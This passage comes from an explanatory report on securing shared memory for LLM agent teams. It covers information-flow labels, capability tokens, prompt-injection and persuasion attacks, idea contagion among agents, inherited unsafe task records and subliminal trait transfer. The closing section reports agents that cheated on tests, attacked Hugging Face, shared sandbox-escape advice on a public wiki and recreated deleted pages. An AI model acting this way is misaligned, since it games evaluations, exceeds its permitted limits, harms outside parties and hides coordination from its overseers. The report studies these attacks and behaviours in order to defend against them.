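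Another obstacle is that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks, so *AutoDojo* (2026) left it out of its own tests on AgentDyn. DRIFT, a system that starts with a plan but checks and sometimes allows changes to it, completed 30% to 37% of AgentDyn's tasks with the three stronger models, while 0.8% to 3.1% of attacks succeeded.

For the small company, a fixed plan works well for "pay the June invoice" but not for "sort out the supplier's complaint". The company could reserve a CaMeL-like system for payments and give more flexible agents no access to the bank.

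### Rights that shrink as agents delegate

If the Planner starts a new agent to handle one invoice, the new agent needs some rights but should never have more than the Planner. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that enforces this limit with capabilities. Each agent has a list of its rights, called a grant, and software creates tokens for those rights when the agent starts. Every operation on files, the network or other outside resources needs a token. A hostile note can cause the model to request an operation outside its grant, but the request fails because the agent has no token for it.

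Let g(a) be agent a's grant, and let g(b) ≤ g(a) mean that b has no right that a lacks. When agent a asks to start agent b, L3M allows it only if g(b) ≤ g(a). It refuses an excessive request outright instead of trimming it. If every agent in a chain starts this way, then

g(aₙ) ≤ ... ≤ g(a₁) ≤ g(a₀),

so the last agent has no right that the first one lacked. Suppose the Planner may pay twelve suppliers up to £5,000 each. It could start an agent that may pay one of them £1,200, but could not start one that may pay a thirteenth.

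Real systems are less tidy, because agents gain resources and people change grants. Eisenach and colleagues proved their guarantees in Lean and list the limits of each:

| Proved guarantee | Limit |
|---|---|
| A new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's | A later grant need only stay within the rights of whoever issues it, who may be a grandparent |
| Every descendant stays within the first agent's grant | Each ancestor's own work branches and mail are extra, and a person can issue wider grants |
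| No agent can grant rights to itself | The proof covers only the records that agents can write |
| All descendants together stay within the first agent's budget of model calls | The proof covers one batch of loans between agents |
| Software creates tokens only for rights in the grant | Checks on the program's code, not a proof, prevent forged tokens |

The guarantees cover individual checks in the running software. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks work together but have not proved this for the whole system.

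Requiring rights to shrink as one agent starts another can also conflict with separation of duty. If the Planner starts the Payer, the Planner must already have every payment right that it passes on. A misled Planner could then start a second Payer and direct it to make a bad payment. The owner should instead grant payment rights directly to the Payer and give the Planner none. In L3M, two agents started side by side cannot send each other mail by default, so the owner would also have to open a channel for the Planner's requests.

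### Choosing badly among permitted actions

Capabilities limit which actions a misled agent can take, but not which permitted action it chooses. If the Payer has tokens for twelve suppliers with a monthly limit of £5,000 each, a hostile note can cost the company at most £60,000 a month, and all of it would go to accounts the owner has approved rather than to a stranger. But the Payer could still pay the wrong supplier or pay the right one twice.

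Narrower tokens reduce this freedom. Santos-Grueiro's system requires separate authority for each important argument, for the action's effect and for carrying the action out, and ties all three kinds of authority to one exact action. This would stop the Payer from combining an account approved on Monday with an amount approved for someone else on Tuesday, which PerMIT's separate approvals allow. The permission to act can be used only once. In 400 tests with coding agents, the system let no unauthorised action through, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks.

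An authorised action can still be a mistake. Santos-Grueiro notes that a software fix may be wrong even when the agent was authorised to make it, and Eisenach and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover whether the model should have made a call. If every token were narrow enough to leave no choice, the owner would have to decide each payment in advance, and the Payer would only carry it out.

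Two permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. Eisenach and colleagues point out that an agent allowed to read a secret key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish. Similarly, a Payer that may read the salary file and email suppliers can disclose everyone's pay without any further permissions.

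## Integrity and confidentiality in one store

A Payer that can read the salary file and email suppliers needs a rule about where salary figures may go. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the classic rules for confidentiality at MITRE in the early 1970s, a few years before Biba's report. Their model gives each subject s and object o a confidentiality level, c(s) and c(o). Biba's strict-integrity rules are the same rules with the comparisons reversed:

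| Model | s may read o | s may write o |
|---|---|---|
| Bell and LaPadula | only if c(o) ≤ c(s) | only if c(s) ≤ c(o) |
| Biba, strict integrity | only if i(s) ≤ i(o) | only if i(o) ≤ i(s) |

Bell and LaPadula's read rule keeps secrets from subjects without clearance. Their write rule stops a cleared subject from copying a secret to a less secret location, even if hostile text has misled it. A Payer cleared to read the salary file could not email a supplier at all, so malicious instructions in an invoice could not make it send the supplier a salary.

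Confidentiality and integrity need separate levels, although a single level L would be simpler. With a single level, a subject could read an item only if L(o) ≤ L(s) for confidentiality and L(s) ≤ L(o) for integrity, so the two levels would have to be equal. The same is true of writing. Each agent could then read and write only at its own level, and the store would split into compartments that never exchange anything. The payment policy and the salary file would have the same level because both matter, and the Bookkeeper could read neither.

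### Two labels and where they lead

With separate labels, data may flow from (c, i) to (c′, i′) only if c ≤ c′ and i ≥ i′. Suppose each label has two values. The rule allows three of the four possible moves in confidentiality and three of the four in integrity, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 of the 16 possible flows. Four of the nine stay within one class. The other five lead towards the class that is both secret and low in integrity, which data cannot leave.

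The company's items fall into the grid as follows, where "public" means that disclosure would do little harm:

| | High integrity | Low integrity |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Payment policy | Web pages, invoices, bank details copied from an invoice |
| **Secret** | Salary file | Cash forecast based on the salary file and the invoices |

The cash forecast is useful to the owner, but no agent may show it to a supplier or base a payment on it. An agent allowed to read all four classes can write only to the forecast's class.

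Label creep is worse with two labels. In the earlier example, 5% of items were low integrity and an agent read 20 items in a session. If 5% of items were also secret, independently of integrity, and the agent could read them all, it would finish the session labeled both secret and low about 41% of the time and stay public and high only about 13% of the time.

Finer labels can reduce the loss. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the FIDES paper, suggests labelling each item with the set of people who may read it and the set who may have written it. When two items are combined, the new label keeps only the readers they share and includes the writers of both. A forecast labelled this way could still go to the company's accountant, which a plain "secret" label might prevent.

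### What a language model changes

A language model that reads both an invoice and the salary file may follow an instruction in the invoice to email out the salaries. Bell and LaPadula's write rule would block that email, but companies make exceptions to it because they sometimes have to share secrets. If an agent can use such an exception, an integrity failure, such as following the invoice's instruction, can lead it to disclose secrets.

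An outsider can get private information from an agent without hiding a command. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that instructs an agent to get consent before answering any request for private information. Attacks that the defence's designers had found earlier leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the private items. Three new attacks, which used only ordinary-looking requests, leaked 43.8% to 75.6%. In one, an outsider invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. The agent treated this as teamwork rather than a request for information, so it never began the consent check.

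The paper's own system, FlowSeal, uses software outside the agent's model to label each sensitive record with its owner and inspect every attempt to write or share. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3%, and the agent still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best rival. FlowSeal uses a model to judge whether a proposed output reveals a protected record, but does not give that model the attacker's conversation. The tests excluded injected commands, so they are evidence only about attacks that use persuasion.

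Confidentiality can also make integrity harder to check. Suppose a note in the store says that salaries leave £20,000 for suppliers in June. An agent checking the note has to read the salary file, which makes its verdict secret too, so a Payer without clearance cannot read it. A certified program could compare two numbers and reveal only whether they match, but a note in prose needs a model to interpret it, and the model might put salary details in its verdict. The company would have to restrict the answer to yes or no and authorise the release of that one bit.

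Provenance creates a similar conflict. Agents act more safely when they can see where an item came from, as the tests with other users' logins showed. But a source list that includes "redundancy plan, draft 2" reveals that the plan exists, even to an agent that cannot open it. After Margalit and colleagues reported the flaw in direct requests to MemClaw, the repaired service answered a forbidden request as though the item did not exist. This stops an agent from learning which items other teams have.

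*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) applies the same idea to labels in LLMbda, a programming language for agents. A program can check whether an item is safe for a particular use, but the result does not reveal the item's actual level. In the company, the monitor could keep the full source list and show the Payer only whether an account number came from the owner's approved list.

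### Releasing one salary safely

If the company never released a secret or endorsed an outside item, the rules could provide noninterference, meaning that untrusted inputs would not affect protected behaviour and secrets would not affect what outsiders see. Real companies sometimes need to release secrets and endorse outside items.

Suppose a mortgage lender emails a form with the salary that an employee claims to earn and asks the company to confirm it. Robust declassification requires that an attacker who interferes with such a release learns no more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, illustrate a violation with one line of code:

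p := u × s

Here s is secret, p is public, and the attacker controls u. If u is 0, someone who only watches p learns nothing, but an attacker who sets u to 1 learns s. In the company, u is anything about the release that the email can influence, including whose salary the agent looks up and where it sends the answer. If the Planner copies these from the email without checking them, a stranger can choose which secret to learn.

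The owner could endorse the details on the form, but endorsement can also be unsafe. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) illustrates this with a password checker that endorses a user's guess before comparing it with the real password. If the checker accepts guesses labelled secret, a faulty program can pass in the real password as the guess, and someone who doesn't know the password gets in. The paper's remedy is transparent endorsement, which permits endorsing data only if whoever supplied it could have read it.

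The mortgage form has the same weakness. If the lender leaves the salary blank, a helpful Bookkeeper might fill it in from the salary file. The comparison would then succeed, and the company would confirm a figure that the lender never supplied.

Nonmalleable information flow combines the two requirements. Declassifying needs a minimum level of integrity, and endorsing is limited to a maximum level of confidentiality. The company could meet both this way:

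1. Software labels the lender's form public and low.
2. The owner phones the lender and endorses the employee's name, the claimed salary and the reply address. This is permissible because the form contains nothing that the lender could not read.
3. Ordinary software compares the claimed salary with the salary file. The result is secret and high.
4. The owner releases a yes or no to the endorsed address. This is permissible because nothing low still influences the result.

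If the Bookkeeper had filled in the salary, the figure would be secret and low-integrity, and the software would not endorse it. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that data in this class cannot leave it, whatever releases and endorsements the program contains.

The order of the steps therefore matters. Once an agent has mixed the salary file with unchecked invoices, the owner cannot safely release or endorse the resulting forecast under these rules. If the owner endorses the invoice totals first, the forecast will be secret but high-integrity, and the owner can later release it to a lender.

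Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing untrusted data in LLMbda can't leak a secret, however an attacker chooses that data, if the program can relax only one of the two labels. Transparent endorsement is still needed for programs that can relax both. The password checker fails because it endorses the guess and then declassifies the result.

These rules do not limit how often the lender may ask, so a dishonest lender could keep sending forms with different figures until the company said yes. They also require a precise label on each value. Cecchetti and colleagues enforce them in a programming language that tracks every variable, but a model's output can depend on anything in its context. The company should therefore leave the comparison and the reply to ordinary software and keep the salary file out of the Bookkeeper's context.

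### What FIDES hides and what it costs

FIDES applies two-part labels to a working agent. The user's request starts as trusted and public. When a tool returns a result with a more restrictive label, the software stores it in a hidden variable, much like a PerMIT handle. The Planner could then forward an invoice to the accountant without reading it. Unlike the original dual-LLM pattern, FIDES leaves harmless results visible, which makes planning easier.

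When the next step depends on what a variable contains, the planning model can query a quarantined model and fix the form of the answer, as in APPA. FIDES also records that form in the label, because a yes or no can carry much less of an attack, or of a secret, than free text. A policy may then accept a yes or no from an invoice but reject a sentence.

These small answers can add up. Seventeen yes-or-no questions can identify any whole-pound salary up to about £131,000, because 2^17 is 131,072. Garby and colleagues also object that nobody can tell from a single run whether a small answer was an intended exception or a leak. A company that uses this feature should limit the number of questions as well as the size of each answer.

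Before each tool call, FIDES can check that nothing untrusted influenced a consequential action, that everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it, or both. The paper describes the integrity check on its own as a form of robust declassification. With only that check, an agent may send a secret to someone who was not previously allowed to read it, provided that no untrusted text influenced the choice.

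The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, once the researchers had excluded a few cases that they thought the benchmark had misjudged. The advantage of hiding data is therefore in how much work the agent can still do. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

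| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding data recovered a good part of the task completion lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policies already allowed most actions and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the remaining failures were by design. For example, some banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids.

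The results provide more evidence about integrity than about confidentiality. In these tests, FIDES hid data only because the data was untrusted, never because it was secret, and the researchers left out the restricted answers.

Garby and colleagues report a smaller loss with a newer agent written in LLMbda. Before it reads any outside text, the agent can list in its plan the outside values it will endorse. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 harmless runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, while CaMeL completed 18 with its policies and 32 without them. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. Without the endorsements, the agent completed 30 runs with Qwen3.7-plus, down from 36. Planned endorsements seem to recover some useful work, though the samples are small and the planning model has to choose the right values to endorse.

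### Labels that name an audience

FIDES's labels last only for a session, so a shared store has to keep its own labels. The per-item labels in *AgentKernel* would cover both untrusted influence and policy. One system would assign them when content arrives, preserve them in memory and check them when an agent acts. *AgentKernel* argues that owners could then safely give agents more access. This is plausible, but it depends on how well the system preserves the labels when a model summarizes the content.

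Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, builds and tests a design for confidentiality alone. Each item's label is its audience, the set of people and agents who were present when the system recorded it. Let V be everyone present in the current conversation. The software admits an item to the model's context only if

V ⊆ A

for some audience A that may see the item. If the software can't identify someone in the conversation, it admits only public items.

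Suppose the owner discusses June's cash with the accountant. The agent may recall that discussion when talking to either of them, but not when a supplier joins the call. If the agent summarizes the discussion together with something the owner told the supplier, the summary's audience is the intersection of the two conversations' audiences, which is only the owner.

The owner can widen an item's audience with a grant, but the software never merges grants. Permission to tell Alice and separate permission to tell Bob do not together allow telling both in one meeting. Summaries do not inherit grants, so a permission for one item cannot extend to others.

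Liu tested the design on 10,000 simulated histories of conversations among several people. None of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item, while a search that ignored audiences put forbidden items into 82% of its contexts. The absence of forbidden items is unsurprising because the software excludes them before searching and the simulation supplied correct identities.

Access control raised recall, the share of relevant, permitted items that appeared among the top five results, by 0.30 compared with the unrestricted search. Facts about other people had been taking up places in the unrestricted results. Access control can therefore make a shared memory more useful, at least where many similar facts belong to different people.

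The company would still need an integrity label for each item as well as an audience, because the audience does not show whether the item is trustworthy. If a supplier lies during a call with the owner, the agent can recall the lie whenever the two speak again without breaching confidentiality.

### How much leaks between agents

Liu's design prevents leaks only if every search applies the audience rule. Margalit and colleagues found that the search filter in MemClaw, a live service, did not work reliably. They created four teams of six agents and had agents search for other teams' private items. The search was supposed to cover only the agent's own team, but it returned the forbidden item in 72 of 164 attempts (44%). It also missed 4 of 28 items that the agent should have found.

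These searches used a credential that covered the whole customer account, so the 44% measures how badly the team filter worked, not how often agents exceeded their own credentials. A store can evidently do badly on one leakage test and pass a different one. In another test from the same study, agents found none of another team's facts in 80 searches, although the true leakage rate in that setting could still be as high as 4.6%.

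*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a private memory for each user and a shared memory for everyone. Its read rule resembles MAP-Graph's but uses current permissions. An agent serving a user may read an item only if the user may currently use every agent that contributed to the item and the agent may currently use every resource the item is based on. If the owner withdraws the Planner's access to the salary file, the Planner can no longer read any note based on that file.

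When Rezazadeh and colleagues granted and withdrew permissions during a test, users reached only the agents and resources open to them at the time. This result is weaker than a measurement of what the stored text revealed would have been. The system uses a model to remove or disguise sensitive details before saving an item, and the researchers acknowledge that models may occasionally breach the policy.

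*GateMem* (2026) tests shared memory on usefulness, access control and deletion together, with 2,218 checks across 91 long conversations. It found a consistent tension among the three in every kind of memory system it tested. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) found little leakage in its tests but warns that this does not justify running a shared memory without access control.

### Separate stores or one labelled store

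The company could avoid much of this by giving each agent a private store and sharing items only deliberately. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current frameworks usually either share everything or isolate each agent completely. Sharing everything leaks private information, and complete isolation stops agents from learning from each other.

The best argument for private stores is that searching a store cannot return an item it doesn't contain. A labelled store has to apply the right rule on every access path, and MemClaw's team rule failed in both search and direct requests. Private stores also keep secrets and untrusted text apart without relying on anyone to label a summary correctly.

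However, isolation has measurable drawbacks. Rezazadeh and colleagues found that when five users asked overlapping questions, sharing a memory reduced calls to outside resources by up to 61% compared with isolated memories, and slightly improved accuracy. All five users had full permissions, so the test doesn't show how much of this benefit would be lost under access control. In the earlier tests on patient records, separate memories would also have lost most of the useful items, while SAFE-Mem's labels lost very few.

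Deliberate sharing still requires a hard decision about what to release. If the Planner decides what to copy from its private store into the Payer's, a language model is authorising the release. Copies can also go stale when the original changes.

Labels can also reduce how many tasks agents complete. FlowSeal's completion rate was only 3.5 percentage points below the best rival's, but in the FIDES tests, policy checks and hidden variables together roughly halved the completion rate on Slack tasks. The difference probably depends on how often a task needs untrusted text to influence an action. Labels have little effect on completion when agents mostly look up facts they are allowed to use.

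For the small company, the evidence favours one shared, labelled store for ordinary business information and a separate store for the few items that would do serious harm if they leaked. A payroll session could read the salary file and the owner's policy but no outside text. Ordinary software could add up the salaries, and the owner could release the monthly total to the shared store. The Planner could then prepare a cash forecast without seeing anyone's pay.

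The bank statement is harder to classify. It lists each employee's salary payment beside payment references that customers typed, so it is both secret and low-integrity when it arrives. Software should separate the salary lines from the customer references before any agent reads them.

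## Influence that spreads through what agents do

The bank statement also records what the agents have done. Suppose a forged invoice misleads the Payer into sending June's payment to account X. The statement lists a payment to account X under the supplier's name, and the Bookkeeper saves a note: "We pay this supplier at account X." The note is accurate, its source is the company's own bank, and no agent copied any text from the forged invoice into it.

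The sixth assumption is that every flow passes through the monitor. Here, the invoice's influence left the store as a payment and came back as a bank record. A monitor that checks only reads and writes of memory items cannot link the payment to the bank record.

Software could track the influence in this case by putting a reference number in every payment. When the number reappears on the statement, the software gives that line the label of whatever the payment was based on, so the Bookkeeper's note still gets a low integrity label. But most effects of an agent's actions come back without a reference number. If the Payer writes to a supplier and the supplier words its next invoice differently as a result, nothing on the invoice shows the Payer's influence.

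### Noninterference

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a property that covers such loops. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can observe. For integrity, the first group is everyone who supplies untrusted text, and nothing they do may change protected behaviour, such as the company's payments.

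Write T for the trusted inputs, U for the untrusted ones and B(T, U) for the protected behaviour that results. Noninterference requires

B(T, U₁) = B(T, U₂) for every T, U₁ and U₂.

A language model's output varies randomly, so the two runs being compared must also use the same random choices.

Suppose the company's June happened twice. The owner types the same requests both times, but the invoices and web pages are entirely different. If the payments are identical whatever the invoices contained, outsiders had no influence on them by any route. Biba's rules compare labels at each access, so they can miss an access that nobody thought to check. Noninterference compares the results, so influence that passes through the bank statement counts as interference even if no rule mentions bank statements.

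The company does not want this property in full, because a new invoice should lead to a new payment. Designers also can't test every pair of runs, so they have to prove the property from how the system works. The property is still a useful standard for judging which influences a set of labels would miss.

### Copied text, adopted goals and hidden traits

Contamination can pass from one agent to another in at least three ways, and different label rules cover them.

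| Route | How it passes on | Label rule that covers it | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | Software or an agent stores or forwards the same words | An origin label that every copy keeps | Copies outside the labelled store |
| Adopted goal or habit | An agent that has read the text behaves differently and writes in its own words | A conservative join over everything the session has read, applied to notes, messages and actions | Effects that come back without a label |
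| Hidden trait | Text that never mentions a trait passes it on to a reader, or to a model trained on the text | The same join, or counting the model itself as an untrusted source | Traits in a model that the system treats as trusted |

An attack can spread without the agent's cooperation. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that some earlier attacks spread because the software copied incoming text and images verbatim into shared memory.

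An adopted goal is harder to trace. If the Bookkeeper reads a persuasive document and starts to favour one supplier, its later notes may share no wording with the document. A filter that looks for matching text would then find nothing, and a second model asked which sources mattered may not identify the document either. The low-water-mark rule still works because it doesn't depend on wording, but the agent's label has to be attached to every message it sends and every action it takes, as well as to what it writes to the store.

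### An idea loose among six coding agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied the second route directly. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads agents that adopt it to pass it on. In their study, six agents worked through a queue of programming tasks. The agents shared files, could message each other and could save notes in a memory file. Five started with ordinary instructions. The sixth was told to hold a particular idea and spread it, and at first its only tool was direct messages.

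The researchers tested four kinds of idea. Concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems were mostly benign, while the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over people were harmful. The researchers had another model write variants of the sixth agent's instructions over several generations, and kept those that spread best.

At the end of each run, the software warned the agents that it would wipe their contexts and gave them one last chance to write to memory. A model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as having adopted the idea only if its file clearly advocated it. This measure suits shared memory because the file is what a later session would read.

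The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Concern for AI welfare spread among agents on all of these models except DeepSeek V3.2, which never wrote it to memory, apparently because it lacked the ability.

In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, most of the agents took up the cause of whales. They wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but they had no email. One agent that had started with ordinary instructions passed the project on to others. The later messages were about sound frequencies and software, so they had little in common with the message that started the project.

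Serious harmful actions were rare. An agent tried a network command in 1 of the 20 runs with Gemini 3 Flash and the idea of AI dominance. Agents much more often changed files so that the idea would persist, and they often discussed converting or shutting out colleagues who had not adopted it.

Adoption depended heavily on which agents could message each other. In the main version, the sixth agent could message everyone. In another, it could message only one colleague, who could message the rest, and adoption was low because the idea usually didn't spread past that colleague. This is a reason for the company to let the Bookkeeper message only one other agent. But in the simulations by Gregory and colleagues, a central go-between spread restrictive labels more widely. A narrow channel seems worth that drawback when the agent at one end reads outsiders' text all day.

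The researchers started these runs by instructing an agent with wording they had optimised. The runs are evidence that an idea can spread from a determined source, but they do not show how often such a source would arise.

### What survives when agents forget

In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and exchanged a few messages. Each new session started with an empty context, so an idea could carry over only in files. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed ideas through up to ten meetings in a row.

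Many ideas changed as they spread. One began as a claim about American dominance and ended as a remark about the computer systems the agents ran on. The share of agents that passed something on did not fall as the content drifted. A filter for the original claim would therefore have missed most later versions.

Ideas kept their content best when they included instructions for agents to copy the text exactly. This makes labels somewhat more useful, since exact copies are the easiest kind of contamination to trace.

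Where an agent stored the idea also affected how often it spread. Each agent had an editable instructions file that the software inserted into its system prompt at the start of every session. In tests of ideas that asked for a specific action, agents that had saved the text in this file passed it on successfully 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in another file, mostly because the latter never brought it up again. Biba's write rule deals with this case well. If standing instructions are labeled high-integrity and the monitor stops low-integrity agents from writing to them, agents will see a contaminated note only when they retrieve it.

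The choice of model again mattered, but its effect was hard to predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of these action requests, even when its own instructions file contained them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the idea of AI dominance in the team, was about as susceptible to the action requests as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Agents with no task or defined role were the most susceptible. Tasks helped mainly by distracting agents, which often did not pass the idea on when they were busy with their project files. Telling agents that they were on a social network also reduced adoption, because they trusted the messages less.

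The best protection was a short paragraph in the agent's instructions warning about self-spreading patterns of thought. It stopped nearly all spread between pairs of agents, and the researchers could not evolve a version of the idea that overcame it. Some warned agents even persuaded the other agent to delete the idea from its file. The company should add such a warning, since it costs almost nothing.

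Relying on the warning alone would be unwise. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested it between pairs of agents, and a whole team might behave differently. The warning also describes messages with a recognisable style, marked by appeals to the reader to preserve them and pass them on. "We pay this supplier at account X" contains no such appeal, but the Bookkeeper would still pass it on because passing on account numbers is its job.

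Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. When they built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, their usual methods produced nothing that spread. They found several attempts on the real Moltbook but no evidence that any had been very successful.

### Taking over unfinished work

An agent may also adopt a habit by continuing another agent's unfinished work. If the Payer's session ends halfway through a job, the next session may start from a saved record of the work so far.

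Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested this with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 scenarios in which agents use real tools inside a sandbox. Each scenario had three versions, in which the agent received a normal task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or a record of work already under way with the instruction to continue. The record included an earlier request, some reasoning, tool results and a prohibited action about to happen. A Qwen model that the researchers had modified to behave unsafely wrote these records. The researchers used protected logs to count only the prohibited actions that the new agent carried out.

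Across four model set-ups, agents did harm in 0% to 5% of normal tasks. After inheriting an unsafe record, they did harm in 40% to 95% of scenarios, which was 5 to 45 percentage points more than when asked directly for the same harmful result with the same tools and targets. An agent that would refuse a bad request may therefore carry out the same request if it looks like work in progress.

This is not evidence of an outbreak that sustains itself. The researchers supplied every unsafe record themselves, and they did not measure whether the agent then passed the behaviour to anyone else. A record inserted as the agent's own past also probably carries more weight than an ordinary message from a colleague. Twenty normal tasks are too few to measure how often an agent starts misbehaving on its own.

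Wu and colleagues describe their account as a hypothesis about how separate pieces could fit together, in which an agent occasionally deviates, others copy it, and some recover. Their benchmark supports the copying step. This result suggests that the company should never store a pending payment as a task for the next session to finish. Software should store it as a proposal, and the new session should need a fresh token to carry it out.

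The researchers also searched 14 public agent-testing set-ups for paths between agents that were supposed to be separate. In one, the default settings of a program called mini-SWE-agent put separate containers (isolated environments on one computer) on the same internal network. The researchers started a small service in one container and read three new messages from it in another. Switching off the receiving container's network blocked the messages. Another program, Harbor, gave each container its own network by default, and a similar attempt failed. The researchers supplied the service's address themselves, so the mini-SWE-agent result shows that a path existed, but not that an agent would have found it.

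### Traits in text that never mentions them

The third route comes from research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences containing only numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model, training it further on those sequences so that its internal weights changed. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

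Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found a similar effect in ordinary prose. Their teacher model paraphrased sentences that might appear in a manual or textbook, and other models confirmed in two rounds of checks that the meaning had not changed. When the teacher favored dolphins, training on its paraphrases raised the student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. The rise was still 18.1 points when every sentence insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for two of the five animals tested, weak for two others, and not statistically distinguishable from chance for owls.

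A filter that reads the text cannot catch this because the text contains no sign of it. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where data came from, or testing the model that wrote it, may still work. A label recording the writer would at least let the company leave out everything a suspect agent had written.

However, these experiments changed the student's weights, whereas an agent that retrieves a note reads it without changing its weights. They do not show that reading ten of the Bookkeeper's notes would give the Payer the Bookkeeper's preferences. The company would face the effect found in the experiments only if it trained a model on its memory store.

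There is less evidence on influence through reading. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a study by Weckbecker and colleagues that uses subliminal learning to spread influence between agents. In the study, an affected agent can shift the dispositions of the agents it talks to without either side noticing. If this also happens in ordinary teams, a join over everything a session has read would cover it, because the join doesn't depend on what the text is about. Any filter or model that judged each note by its content would miss it.

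Researchers disagree about the cause of subliminal learning, which affects how worried anyone should be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small correction, so that the new weights are

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. The effect rose with r, then fell, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the surroundings. In one case, a model normally chose the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt.

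Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the trait is in the data whether or not a student learns it. Their method searches for the instruction that would best explain a set of number sequences, and in 18 of 20 attempts it produced an instruction that named the teacher's favourite animal. They also produced the effect in models that had shown none, by changing how they trained the student.

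Other researchers have looked for the cause in individual tokens. Some propose that making a model more likely to produce one token unavoidably makes some unrelated tokens more likely too. Others propose that the effect comes from the few places where a teacher with the trait would choose a different token from one without it. Hiding those places during training removed the effect.

The first two findings are compatible. The text can carry a trace of its writer's instructions, while the training method determines whether a student picks it up. In that case, Nief and colleagues are right that the channel is fragile, but a company could not count on it staying closed if the company changed its training method. For a store that agents only read, the other two routes deserve more attention.

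### A message board and a wiki that nobody planned as memory

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI built themselves a shared memory. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company and then wrote an account of what happened, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

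OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents noticed traces of one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and one set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

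The board served as a shared store. An agent that arrived knowing nothing could read what others had tried, take an assignment and leave results for agents that started later. Mistakes also spread through the board. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions, and at least one important newcomer got this idea from the board. Much of the later work was an attempt to get around this nonexistent check.

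More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the board's wider effort to cheat and because they tended to help their "peers". This resembles the pattern in RogueHandoff-20, where agents continued work they would have been less likely to begin. But many of the agents had the same kind of impossible task, so a shared motive explains part of what might look like contagion.

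The investigation focused on one week, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they took no payment and that the report mentions every important removal.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents used a public website for the same purpose. On DSEWiki, a little-used German wiki about programming, they left each other test answers and advice on getting round restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names the agents had chosen for themselves. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. One agent may have used several names, so these figures don't show how many agents took part.

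Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents used wikis as improvised message boards. According to the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page, the agents reportedly made backup pages when a moderator deleted theirs, and OpenAI disputed the word "hacking". Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers have since found more such sites.

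It is not clear how so many agents arrived at the same wiki. Discussing both incidents, Wu and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned its location through an unnoticed internal channel, but they also consider it possible that the agents had common inputs or found the wiki independently.

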